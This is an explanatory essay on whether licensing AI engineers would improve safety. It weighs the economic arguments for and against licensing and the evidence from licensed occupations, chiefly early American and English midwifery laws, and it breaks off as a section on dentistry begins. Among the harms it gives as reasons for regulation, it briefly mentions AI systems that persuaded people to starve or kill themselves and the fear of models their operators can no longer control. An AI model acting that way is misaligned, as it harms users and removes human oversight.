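# Would Licensing AI Engineers Improve Safety? Evidence from Other Licensed Occupations

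## What a professional license is

Occupational licensing requires a person to get legal permission, usually from a state board, before doing a given kind of work for pay. In the United States, physicians, lawyers, dentists and some engineers need a license, but the people who build artificial intelligence do not. Some lawyers want to change that. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licenses for AI engineers, meaning the people who design, train, test or deploy AI systems, whatever their job titles.

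Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company approves a model knowing that its safety tests are incomplete, and the model does serious harm. Today her employer can fire her, but a competitor can hire her the next week. Under a licensing law, a board could investigate her and revoke her license, and then no company in the state could legally employ her to do that work. Would that threat, along with the required training and exams, make serious failures rarer? The answer depends on what licensing has done in occupations that have been licensed for a century, and on how closely AI work resembles them.

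Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy positions of five of the best-known companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Research scientists, software engineers, data specialists and safety testers work together on each model, nearly all of them as employees.

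### Registration, certification and license

Registration is the lightest way to regulate an occupation. A worker files a name, address and qualifications with a public office, perhaps pays a fee or posts a bond, and may then start work. California regulates process servers, who deliver court papers, this way. Under certification, a government agency or private body tests applicants' skills and gives a title to those who pass, but others may do the same work without the title. Car mechanics are a standard American example. When an occupation is licensed, as medicine is, working in it for pay without a license is illegal.

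*The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) ranks the three in that order of strictness. Registration counts as less strict than certification, even though it is compulsory and certification is voluntary, because it requires no test.

A credential is a license if a person may not lawfully do the work without it, whatever the credential is called. A "registered" nurse holds a license. So, in effect, does a "certified" nurse aide in an American nursing home, because nobody may do that job in a federally regulated facility without the certificate. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) uses the nurse aide as an example to warn state officials that the everyday names can mislead.

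### How a license works

A license has three working parts: entry requirements, a scope of practice and discipline.

Entry requirements determine who may start practicing. They usually combine a course of study, supervised experience and an examination. Many occupations also require continuing education after entry.

The scope of practice is the list of tasks that only license holders may perform. Kleiner, a labor economist, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee two examples. Dental hygienists may not perform certain tasks or open their own offices, because the law reserves that work for dentists. A licensed practical nurse in a hospital may not take over a task reserved for respiratory therapists, because the nurse's license does not cover it.

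Licensing boards can discipline license holders who fall short. State medical boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the license, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Unlike dismissal by an employer, a board's discipline still applies when the person takes another job.

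Revoking a certificate takes away only a title, but revoking a license bars the worker from the tasks reserved for license holders, known as the scope of practice. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, proposes accredited degrees for AI engineers, a mandatory license to practice, codes of conduct, and suspension or revocation for those who break them. A legislature that took up this proposal would have to define the reserved tasks. If only license holders could "train a frontier model", somebody would have to decide whether that includes filtering the training data or writing the software that schedules the chips.

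Nebraska has written conditions for when an occupation should be licensed, and the National Governors Association shares them with other states. The work must carry enough potential for public harm to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must be so independent that close supervision is impossible. Their scope of practice must be clearly distinguishable from that of other regulated professions, and their tasks must not be mostly things the general public does anyway. AI engineering at a frontier company easily meets the condition on potential harm. It fits the independence condition less well, because these engineers work in teams and under managers, and the condition on scope less well still. This does not rule out a license, since hospital surgeons also work in teams, but potential harm alone is not enough to justify one.

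### The doctor, the hospital and the drug

Surgery in a hospital depends on three separate permissions. The surgeon has a license from the state medical board, the hospital has its own license, and the drugs have approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the surgeon operates drunk, the medical board can revoke the surgeon's license while the hospital stays open. If the hospital has too few nurses on its wards, regulators can act against it without affecting its doctors' licenses. If a drug turns out to damage the liver, the FDA can take it off the market even if everyone who worked on it was competent and honest.

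Economists who study occupational licensing mean permission for a person to do a type of work, such as surgery. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) separates licenses held by individual workers from business licenses, which are held by firms. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) excludes permits for restaurants, hotels and slaughterhouses from its count of the country's licensing boards because those permits go to businesses. Government permission for a product, such as a drug, is called approval regulation. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who works on the FDA, defines it as a required minimum of experiments on a product combined with government permission that depends at least partly on those experiments.

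In AI policy, "licensing" has referred to licensing people, firms and products, and it often appears alongside "developer", which can mean a person or a firm. The 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a "licensing regime" for companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. Its "developers" are firms, which would have to maintain risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the same text for licensing *models*. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wrote about licensing "AI software" in one sentence and licensing firms in the next.

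The comparison with drugs has been popular for several years. Carpenter traces it to 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for an FDA-like regime, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that models be "safe before sale". *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. Penn LDI describes a hybrid scheme in which a medical AI system would hold a license, with a scope of practice and a board to review its performance, much as a doctor does.

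Proposals to license the engineers are rarer. Sharma presents hers as a way to focus on the individuals with "the actual power to shape AI" rather than on AI companies, and the Lawfare essay criticized regulators for discussing company licenses while leaving out engineers. The law has so far focused on companies. California's SB 53 places its duties on firms, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the law's first year.

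Supporting one of these policies is no particular reason to support the others. An approval system like Hinton's could stop the release of an unsafe model without restricting anyone's right to work. Licensing engineers, without any other policy, could keep a reckless engineer out of the industry, but the company could still release an unsafe model.

### How common licenses are, and who runs the boards

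Licensing was unusual in the middle of the twentieth century. State licensing laws covered about 4.5 percent of American workers in the 1950s, Hur and colleagues note, and by 2008 about 29 percent of workers had a license from some level of government. The newest official figure is lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share with a license at 21.6 percent, or roughly 35 million people. (The average covers eleven months, because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.)

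Differences in measurement can explain the gap between 29 and 21.6 percent, so the gap doesn't show that licensing is declining. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?* attributes the apparent drop after 2008 to changes in methods and data sources, and gives the range as between a fifth and a third of workers. Some researchers also count all workers whose occupation has a licensing law, while others count only those who hold a license. For example, most American engineers work in fields with licensing statutes but never get a license.

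Licensing rates vary widely by occupation. In 2025, 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians had a license, as did 59.8 percent of people in legal occupations and 19.1 percent in architecture and engineering. In computer and mathematical occupations, the category closest to AI engineering, only 6.4 percent had one, and some of them presumably got it for another occupation, such as teaching. A licensing law for AI engineers would therefore apply to a workforce with very little experience of licenses.

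Carollo and colleagues assembled a database of state and federal licensing rules from 1870 to 2020, covering more than 250 occupations, and found evidence that both consumer protection and lobbying helped licensing spread. States were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes have serious consequences for consumers, and they tended to do so earlier. Across nine large occupations, the probability that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Competition from immigrants also made regulation more likely, as one would expect if established workers wanted to keep newcomers out.

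The same database shows that states eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licenses, and seldom repealed a license. Anyone who proposes a voluntary certificate for AI engineers as a modest first step should therefore consider that it may later become a license. The pattern doesn't prove that certification leads to licensing, since states may have first certified occupations that they would have licensed anyway.

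A board usually administers a professional license, and most boards consist largely of the people they regulate. Allensworth, a law professor, read the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 1,515, or 85 percent, must have a majority of active license holders. She argues that license holders have even more control in practice, because seats for members of the public often stand empty and some boards do not let those members vote. About 78 percent of the boards have explicit authority to write rules as well as apply them.

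A reason for the arrangement is that it takes a dentist to tell whether another dentist's work was negligent. Vanderbilt Law School, where Allensworth teaches, describes the usual defense as a "grand bargain" in which a profession escapes government interference and in return regulates itself for the public's safety. The danger is that members will protect their own incomes instead. The Supreme Court addressed that danger in a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, holding that a board controlled by active members of the occupation can face antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it.

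A board of AI engineers would have an extra difficulty because people with current experience of frontier models work for a handful of companies. If they made up the board, they would often have to judge their own colleagues or a direct competitor's staff. Dentists mostly work in small practices scattered across a state, so dental boards have this problem less often.

### What safety means here

Safety can mean at least three things in this debate, and a license might help with one and do nothing for another.

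The most familiar kind of harm is to users, such as patients, who choose a product or service and suffer when it is bad. Much of the traditional case for licensing concerns this harm. Sharma's examples from AI include systems that persuaded people to starve or kill themselves. A second kind is harm to third parties, who never chose the product. Sharma mentions innocent people arrested because of AI, and an example from older engineering is a pedestrian hurt when a badly designed bridge collapses. The third kind is the rare large accident, in which one failure hurts many people at once. For frontier AI, the usual fears are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its own operators can no longer control.

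Boards rely heavily on complaints, and the three kinds of harm produce very different numbers of them. An injured patient knows who the doctor was, but a man arrested because of a false match may never find out which software produced it, let alone which engineer trained the model. With a rare large accident, there may be nothing to complain about until it is too late for discipline to matter. Carpenter argues that even drug-style approval fits frontier models poorly, because the harms AI could cause are deeply uncertain and may spread from one place to another.

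The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to learn whether a license works. Suppose a type of disaster would happen on average once in fifty years without licensing and once in a hundred years with it. The chance of having no such disaster in fifty years would be about 37 percent in the first case and 61 percent in the second. So even if licensing halved the risk, fifty years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that it had. Researchers can count thousands of infected wounds or failed inspections and compare states with different rules, but for the largest accidents they have to reason from near misses and the causes of past disasters in older fields.

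## How licensing could raise or lower quality

The usual economic argument for licensing starts with buyers who cannot tell good work from bad. Akerlof (1970) illustrated the problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner knows his car's quality and values the car at that number, and that buyers would value it at 1.5 times that number. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should sell. But buyers can see only the price. At a price of 1, owners keep every car better than 1, so the cars on offer average 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, more owners withdraw, the average drops to 0.375, and buyers refuse again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

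If patients cannot identify the best doctors, all doctors must charge about the same fee, and the most talented people may choose careers that reward their ability. In 1979 the economist Leland showed that a minimum standard can sometimes repair such a market. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, a survey of the field, explains that the standard keeps out the least skilled, and the higher earnings that follow attract more able people. Leland found gains only in some types of market, and he added that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreed that markets where buyers cannot judge quality are common. But he showed that the benefit of a minimum standard also depends on what suppliers give up to enter the trade, so buyers' ignorance alone does not justify a license.

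Buyers' ignorance about quality does not favor licensing over milder remedies. Akerlof listed licensing as one remedy, alongside guarantees, brand names and hotel chains. Certification also gives buyers the missing information but leaves them free to hire someone cheaper. Svorny notes that Leland preferred certification to licensing.

A frontier AI company can judge an engineer it hires much better than Akerlof's buyer can judge a car. It can interview her, set her test problems, read her code for months and dismiss her. Svorny thinks licenses for dental and physician assistants are redundant because the dentist or hospital employing the assistants can judge their work. The lemons argument therefore gives little support to licensing AI engineers. The company's customers may well be unable to judge its models, but they are buying from the company, not the engineer.

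### Careful work and harm to outsiders

A competent worker may still cut corners when nobody can check the work. Economists call this moral hazard, and Shapiro (1986) argued in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* that compulsory training can reduce it. Svorny explains that training makes good work easier. An electrician who has wired hundreds of panels needs little extra effort to wire the next one properly, so he is more likely to do so even when a wall will hide the result.

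Shapiro argues that licensing may produce a net gain if buyers cannot observe how much training a worker has. If they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because buyers who wanted a highly trained worker could already have chosen one. Even when there is a net gain, buyers who care a lot about quality benefit, while those who would have settled for something cheaper lose. AI companies can read a résumé, so it seems doubtful that engineers' training is hidden from them, except perhaps safety training that a degree does not reveal.

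Svorny adds a different incentive, the threat of losing the license. By restricting entry, licensing raises license holders' pay above that of similar workers without a license. Suppose this wage premium is $30,000 a year and a worker has twenty years left in her career. Losing her license would then cost her $600,000, before discounting future earnings. A court might be unable to collect a fine that large, because people can hide assets or go bankrupt. Certification creates no comparable threat, since competition from uncertified workers would erode the premium. On this view, the high pay that critics complain about helps deter misconduct, but only if a board is likely to discover misconduct and act on it. Svorny thinks the argument weakens when hospitals are liable for their doctors' mistakes and review their work.

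The argument that applies best to AI concerns harm to third parties. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) opposed medical licenses but conceded that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic. He saw no ground for the state to intervene when a doctor harms only a patient who chose him, but neighbors who catch the disease made no such choice. Certification may not protect them, because the patient can knowingly choose a cheap, uncertified doctor and put others at risk. Similarly, a frontier AI company might judge its engineers' abilities accurately and still prefer people who work fast, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. A license could help if its requirements reduced that harm, but whether they would is an empirical question.

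### Who sets the requirements

Critics of licensing doubt that the requirements would be chosen with people outside the profession in mind. Friedman's main example was the American Medical Association (AMA). Nearly every state required doctors to graduate from an approved school, and the states generally used the AMA's list of approved schools. During the Depression, an AMA council wrote to medical schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly. Within a year or two, Friedman writes, every school had cut admissions. He also pointed out that the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians to practice in the five years after Hitler took power than in the five years before, despite the large number of refugees.

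Friedman thought most doctors sincerely wanted high standards and were not plotting to raise their incomes. But he thought they failed to notice that allowing only the best doctors to practice leaves some patients without a doctor. He compared this to banning the sale of any car worse than a Cadillac.

His evidence is suggestive, but he did not report how many refugee doctors applied and were refused. Svorny cites later studies in which medical school enrollment rose and fell with demand from applicants and donors, which is hard to reconcile with tight control by the AMA.

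Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, turned the complaint into a general hypothesis: "every industry or occupation that has enough political power" to use the state will try to control entry. A barber gains a lot from keeping out competitors, while each customer loses too little on each haircut to make lobbying worthwhile. Stigler tested whether states licensed eleven occupations earlier where they were larger and more concentrated in cities. All the statistically significant results matched his prediction, but more than half the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". The test therefore gives only weak support to what became a famous hypothesis.

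Economists soon replaced the strong version with one of competing interests, in which the industry is always heard and anyone else has to organize, according to a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket (2021). That fits Carollo and colleagues' finding that both consumer protection and lobbying helped licensing spread.

Stigler reasoned that employers can oppose licensing more effectively than customers, who are scattered. In his data for 1960, about 40 percent of the members of licensed professions worked for somebody else, compared with 88 percent in unlicensed professions. He expected a small occupation with only a few employers, all in one industry, to have trouble getting a license at all. AI engineers at frontier companies closely fit that description. If a license did pass, the companies would probably have strongly influenced its requirements, and they might accept ones that they could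 meet easily but a start-up could not. The danger from incumbents may therefore come less from the engineers than from their employers, whereas in medicine it comes from the practitioners.

### When people turn to worse substitutes

Licensing can also lower quality by making good work expensive. Svorny lists studies of optometrists, dentists, plumbers and others in which stricter rules were associated with higher costs, prices or earnings. In a review for the FTC, Cox and Foster found that licensing frequently raises prices and that many restrictions do not appear to improve quality, though they did not rule out that some licenses are worth their cost.

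When prices rise, some people do the work themselves, hire someone illegally or go without. Researchers who look only at license holders miss what happens to these people. Friedman compared this to judging a medical treatment by its survivors. It therefore helps to separate *quality delivered* (how well license holders work) from *quality received* (the results for everyone who needed the work done).

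Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of every 100 jobs fail without licensing. With licensing, license holders fail on only 3 percent of their jobs, but they charge more, so customers give 20 of the 100 jobs to amateurs, who fail on 8 percent. The overall failure rate is still 4 percent.

| | Jobs | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without licensing | 100 | 4% | 4.0 |
| With licensing: license holders | 80 | 3% | 2.4 |
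| With licensing: amateurs | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |
| With licensing: total | 100 | 4% | 4.0 |

Licensed practitioners' work has improved by a quarter, but the work customers receive is no better overall. Failures would have fallen to 3.5 if only 10 jobs had moved to amateurs, and risen to 4.5 if 30 had moved.

To find the break-even point in general, let f0 be the failure rate without licensing, fL the rate of license holders, fD the rate on displaced jobs, and d the share of jobs displaced. Licensing leaves total failures unchanged when

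(1 − d) × fL + d × fD = f0

and solving for d gives

d = (f0 − fL) / (fD − fL).

With the numbers above, d = (4 − 3) / (8 − 3), or 20 percent. The threshold is lower if the substitutes are worse. If amateurs failed on 20 percent of jobs, licensing would do net harm once about 6 percent of the work moved to them. Jobs that nobody does also count as displaced, with fD as the chance that leaving a job undone causes harm. If displaced jobs fail no more often than jobs did before licensing (fD at or below f0), no amount of displacement can cause net harm.

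*Accidents will happen?* (2004) combined a national survey of young people with death records to examine how state child care regulations affected children's injuries. Requiring the directors of day care centers to have more education reduced accidental injuries. But it also pushed some children out of care, and those children faced a higher risk of injury.

Licensing cannot shift work to amateurs when no amateur could do it. Few people will attempt their own heart surgery, though some might travel abroad for it. Similarly, the higher cost of licensed engineers will not lead amateurs to train frontier models themselves, because the computing power alone would cost far too much. This removes one of the main objections to licensing, at least in its usual form.

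Companies have their own substitutes, however. They could move the reserved tasks to another country or redefine jobs so that unlicensed staff may do them. If licensing made qualified testers scarce, companies might also run fewer safety tests on each model and miss more of the dangerous faults, even if each test was done competently. For AI engineers, d is better understood as the share of safety-relevant work that companies move, relabel or drop, and no one knows how large that share would be.

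### How researchers try to isolate the effect

The simplest method is to compare states with different rules, but states differ in many other ways. Svorny gives the example of rich consumers, who may demand better work and also support stricter licensing. A strict state would then have better work even if its rules did nothing. Researchers have also often used exam pass rates to measure strictness, but a low pass rate can mean a hard exam or a weak group of candidates.

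*Difference-in-differences* deals with some of this by comparing changes in places that adopted a rule with changes over the same period in places that did not. Suppose one state starts licensing electricians and its failed inspections fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 jobs, while those in a neighboring state with no new law fall from 48 to 44. The estimated effect of the license is the first decline minus the second, or 6 fewer failed inspections per 1,000 jobs. Economists have used this method to study early midwifery laws.

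The estimate is right only if the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. If the first state passed its law after a deadly fire, electricians there may have become more careful anyway. Legislators also tend to exempt people already in the occupation ("grandfathering"). A new entry requirement then takes effect slowly, as exempt workers retire, and a study that stops after five years may measure little of its effect.

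Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a pass mark. If the mark is 70, candidates who scored 69 and 70 probably differ more in luck than in ability, so a difference in their later work is likely to come from the license. The method is convincing but covers only borderline candidates. It also requires that people who failed can still do the work somewhere, perhaps on a temporary permit, so it cannot be used where a license is strictly enforced.

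Most proposals for AI engineers would create a new license, so studies of first-time licensing are more relevant to them than studies of longer courses or harder exams. A state that licenses an occupation for the first time forces some people out and puts the rest under a disciplinary board. If it later adds 200 hours of classes, the board and the ban on unlicensed work stay the same. The extra classes might be useless even if the original license saved lives, so a good estimate of their effect may not apply to a new license.

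Even studies of whether to license at all cover only some occupations. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some states license more than others, and found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. They estimated that licensing reduced welfare overall, but its effects looked more favorable in occupations where licensing is more common. Their average estimate is therefore a poor guide to medicine, which every state licenses. Nobody can say which group AI engineering would resemble.

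Many studies find no clear effect on quality, but some were too small to detect one. If the estimate is zero but the margin of error runs from a 30 percent fall in failures to a 30 percent rise, the license could still have prevented a quarter of all failures. Other studies measured quality poorly. Researchers have used the length of eye exams, complaints to boards and, for electricians, deaths by electric shock. A longer eye exam might be more thorough or just padded. Complaints may increase because a new board has made it easier to complain. Deaths by electric shock include people who tried their own repairs, so they partly reflect quality received. A finding of no effect is good evidence that the true effect is close to zero only if the estimate is precise and the measure tracks the harm people care about.

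### Why rare disasters are almost invisible

Suppose a type of disaster happens once in 1,000 site-years (a site-year is one plant or laboratory operating for one year), and a license would reduce the risk by 10 percent. A researcher who compares T site-years at licensed sites with T at unlicensed sites should expect 0.001 × T disasters at the unlicensed sites and 0.0009 × T at the licensed ones, a difference of 0.0001 × T.

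Chance also moves both counts. If disasters strike independently, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the two expected counts added together, or √(0.0019 × T). By the usual convention, a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist. That requires the expected difference to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

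0.0001 × T = 2.8 × √(0.0019 × T)

The study would need about 1.5 million site-years in each group, or 3 million altogether. If fifty laboratories in the world did this kind of work, it would take 60,000 years. A license that halved the risk would be easier to detect, but the study would still need about 47,000 site-years in each group.

Detecting a 10 percent reduction in disasters is difficult because it would take roughly 1,500 disasters in the unlicensed group. Detecting the same reduction in a surgical infection that follows one operation in a hundred would also take about 1,500 cases, but 150,000 operations in each group would be enough for that, and large hospital systems have records on this scale. The calculation also understates the difficulty for AI, because it treats sites as independent. If several companies rely on the same flawed safety test, their failures will tend to happen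 at the same time, and researchers will learn less from each one.

Near misses, such as models that fail a safety test shortly before release, are more common than disasters, so researchers could count those instead. But near misses are useful only if their causes also cause disasters. Licensing could also distort the count, because engineers with a professional duty to report problems might report twice as many. A license that made the work safer would then appear to have made it more dangerous.

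## Evidence from medicine, midwifery and dentistry

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared deaths before and after these laws and found that licensing reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7 to 8 percent.

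State midwifery laws are unusually well suited to studying the effects of licensing. Illinois was the first state to regulate midwifery, in 1877, so most of these laws created a license where there had been none. At the time, most women gave birth at home, where one doctor or midwife was solely responsible for mother and child. In a modern hospital, many specialists treat the same patient, so researchers can rarely trace the result to one occupation's license.

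Deaths in childbirth were also common enough for a change in the death rate to be detectable. Over the whole period, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, a bacterial infection of the reproductive tract. Around 1900 it accounted for nearly half of these deaths, and among women of childbearing age only tuberculosis killed more.

### What the midwife laws required

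Some of the midwifery laws required very little. Mississippi required no exam or schooling, and officials judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school of midwifery and a passing grade on an exam set by the state's medical examiners. One surviving Wisconsin exam has twelve questions, including how to tell whether the baby is in a normal position and what the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy are.

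Much of the instruction covered what midwives should not do. Several states barred them from using forceps or giving drugs, and three prohibited vaginal examinations, which could carry infection into the body. New Jersey and Washington required them to call a physician if labor became abnormal. In South Carolina, a midwife had to attend four deliveries while observed by a public health nurse, who checked that the midwife followed instructions and kept clean.

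Doctors did much to bring about these laws. They and public health officials blamed midwives for puerperal fever. Some wanted to abolish midwifery, while others thought that impractical and settled for licensing. The accusation was largely unfair. Studies at the time found that mothers died more often with doctors than with trained midwives, probably because doctors used forceps too readily and attended births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence to defend themselves. The laws still seem to have saved lives, so the motives of a license's supporters are a poor guide to its effects.

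### How the estimate works

Anderson and colleagues copied out death counts by state and year from the Census Bureau's annual volumes, which covered ten states in 1900 and all 48 by 1933. That gave them 1,296 state-years, with figures from both before and after the law for 18 states. Their basic equation is a form of difference-in-differences:

ln(M) = b × L + controls + state effect + year effect + error

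M is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if midwives needed a license and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for anything that made a state permanently more dangerous, such as poverty. The year effect accounts for anything that changed in every state at once, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The estimated effect of the law is b.

The simplest version of the equation gives b = −0.076. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means a fall of 7.3 percent (e^(−0.076) − 1 = −0.073). The estimate barely changes after controlling for each state's racial and urban make-up, number of physicians, rules for physicians, women's suffrage, federal spending on maternal health, and deaths from typhoid and bovine tuberculosis (as signs of dirty water and milk). Allowing each state its own long-run trend gives b = −0.077 with a standard error of 0.026.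 This implies a fall of roughly 3 to 12 percent, so the laws almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Several checks support the view that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths. Maternal deaths did not start to fall before the laws passed. If the spread of knowledge about germs had caused the fall, deaths from other infections should have fallen too, but the laws had no measurable relation to deaths from tetanus, or to deaths from sepsis outside childbirth. Midwives and doctors also do not seem to have begun hiding maternal deaths out of fear by writing "peritonitis" or "nephritis" on the certificate. Deaths under those headings did not rise, and neither did all other deaths among women aged 15 to 44. The laws also had no visible connection with the move to hospital births, though only five states had suitable hospital records from before and after their laws.

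The effect grew with time, from a 6 to 7 percent reduction in deaths one or two years after a law took effect to an 8 to 11 percent reduction after five years or more. Some states grandfathered established midwives, which may explain the delay. The growth also means the method may understate the benefit, because it partly compares states that had just passed a law with states where an older law was still reducing deaths.

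City records show a similar but less robust result. Across 539 cities and towns from 1900 to 1917, licensing was associated with a fall of about a fifth in maternal deaths. The estimated fall shrinks to 6.7 percent, and is only marginally significant, when the analysis allows each city its own trend.

The 7.3 percent overall fall in deaths implies a larger fall among the midwives' own patients. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If the laws affected only those births, and those mothers had started with the same death rate as others, their death rate must have fallen by about 18 percent (7.3 / 0.40). By 1935 midwives attended at most 13 percent of births, and the same calculation gives a fall of at least 56 percent. It is hard to believe that a few lessons in hygiene had so large an effect. The required fall may be smaller in several of the states that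 adopted the laws late, such as Georgia and North Carolina, because these were southern states with large black populations, and black mothers used midwives far more than white mothers did. Consistent with this, the estimated benefit is concentrated in states with larger black populations, and there is no measurable effect in the rest.

The results for infants are weaker, and Anderson and colleagues regard them as less definitive. Infant deaths fell by 2.6 percent in the state records, which is on the edge of statistical significance, and did not fall in the city records. Deaths among nonwhite infants fell by 9.6 percent, and so did deaths from diarrhea among children under two in the cities. But states and cities were running many other campaigns for infants in those years, including dairy inspections and visits to encourage breastfeeding, and some of these may have coincided with the midwife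 laws.

### Why a midwife's license worked

Under the laws, midwives learned practices that were already known to work. Anyone could learn in an afternoon to scrub her hands, boil her instruments and send for help when a labor went wrong. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 percent, as one would expect from cleaner hands and fewer interventions. Deaths from other causes, such as hemorrhage, fell by about 7 percent, perhaps because midwives recognized trouble sooner and called a doctor in time.

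Many midwives also still needed training. South Carolina's director of child hygiene described the typical midwife before the 1920 law as an elderly relative or family friend who could not write her own name. The description is condescending, but it suggests that a little instruction might have helped a great deal. Maternal deaths were common enough that officials could see within a few years whether their law was working. A state with 50,000 births a year would have had about 325 maternal deaths, and licensing would have prevented about 20 of them.

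It is harder to say which part of the laws reduced deaths, because they combined instruction, rules about what a midwife could do, supervision, and a ban on anyone who did not comply. In eight of the 18 states, applicants could qualify after basic instruction from a nurse or county health officer, and even these undemanding laws reduced deaths by about 5 percent. States that relied on an exam did no better. States that required midwifery school appear to have done considerably better, with deaths falling by perhaps 13 percent, but there were only five of them and the difference could be due to chance.

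A state might have got some of the benefit without a license, by offering free training or enforcing a few hygiene rules. North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient, and banned drug addicts from the work, more than twenty years before it required a license. But the benefit was greatest in cities and towns, where by most accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly, which suggests that compulsion mattered.

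Expensive licenses can leave people with worse help or none, but there is little sign that the midwifery laws did this. Census returns show slightly more professional midwives after the laws, though the increase could be due to chance. The census missed most of the neighbors and relatives who occasionally attended births, so we can't tell from it how many stopped. But the death records include their patients and those of doctors, so the 7 to 8 percent fall in mortality is an estimate of how much the care people received improved. Few studies of licensing measure this.

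AI engineering meets at most one of the three conditions that held for midwives. It has no equivalent of hand-washing, a practice that would reliably make a frontier model safe but that many engineers have never learned, and the disasters people fear most happen too rarely to be counted. If engineers now neglect some modest but good habits, such as keeping records of tests, a license could still enforce them.

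### The English midwives and their doctors

England passed its own Midwives Act in 1902. New midwives had to complete an approved course, but until 1910 women who already had a year's experience and a good character, known as "bona-fide" midwives, could register without one. Both groups had to follow the same rules on hygiene and when to call a doctor, and both faced inspection.

Reid (2012), in *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook*, used health visitors' registers from Derbyshire, which recorded who delivered each baby and what happened afterwards. The registers cover 51,376 births from 1917 to 1922, of which 43,274 had records complete enough to analyze. The odds ratios below compare the odds of each kind of death with the odds when a trained midwife delivered the baby alone. Reid adjusted them for influences such as twins, birth order, social class and the influenza epidemic where these mattered.

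| Attendant | Stillbirth | Baby died in first week | Mother died within six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained midwife | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bona-fide midwife | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.21 (could be chance) |
| Doctor | 1.88 | 1.97 | 2.42 |

Doctors' patients had the worst results, though some of them were surely harder cases. Women who had lost a baby before were a little more likely to book a doctor, but when Reid adjusted for this, the results didn't change. Doctors would also have met unexpected complications, just as midwives did. Trained midwives called for medical help in 23 percent of their deliveries, and the odds of a stillbirth were 3.9 times as high in those cases as in the rest. If doctors were as good as the midwives and had the same proportion of difficult births, their average odds would be about 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 3.9, or 1.7 times those in deliveries where midwives didn't call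 for help. That explains most of the excess in stillbirths, but much less of the excess in mothers' deaths, of which the sample had only 99.

Infection may explain more of the difference. There were 69 reported cases of puerperal fever per 10,000 births booked with doctors, and 12 per 10,000 booked with midwives. The doctors had by far the longest training in the table, but they did not have to follow the midwives' strict disinfection procedures. Bona-fide midwives, who had no formal training but had to follow those procedures, had no more fever cases than trained midwives. Rules and inspection seem to have mattered at least as much as qualifications here.

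Yet the country's rates of stillbirth and maternal death did not improve over the first three decades of the century, even as trained midwives replaced untrained ones. Reid thinks the Act's rules may be the reason. A midwife could not use instruments and had to call a doctor for any abnormality. As midwives became more obedient, they called doctors more often, in 9.4 percent of their deliveries in 1919 and 11.4 percent in 1921. Doctors then used forceps in about half of difficult or delayed labors, and some of those women would have been safer without them. Better midwives may therefore have put more women at risk by calling doctors more often. Swedish midwives learned to use instruments themselves, and Reid speculates that English mothers would have done better under that arrangement.

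This evidence does not test the Act's effect. Reid compared attendants within one county after the law was in force, and flat national death rates do not show what would have happened without it. American laws also required midwives to call doctors, and maternal deaths fell in the states with those laws relative to other states. But the Derbyshire records do illustrate how a scope of practice can harm patients when it assigns the hardest cases to a more prestigious group that gets worse results.

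### Stricter rules for dentists and nurses

By the later twentieth century, every American state licensed doctors and dentists, so researchers could no longer compare states that required a license with states that didn't. Instead, they compared states with strict licensing rules to states with lenient ones.

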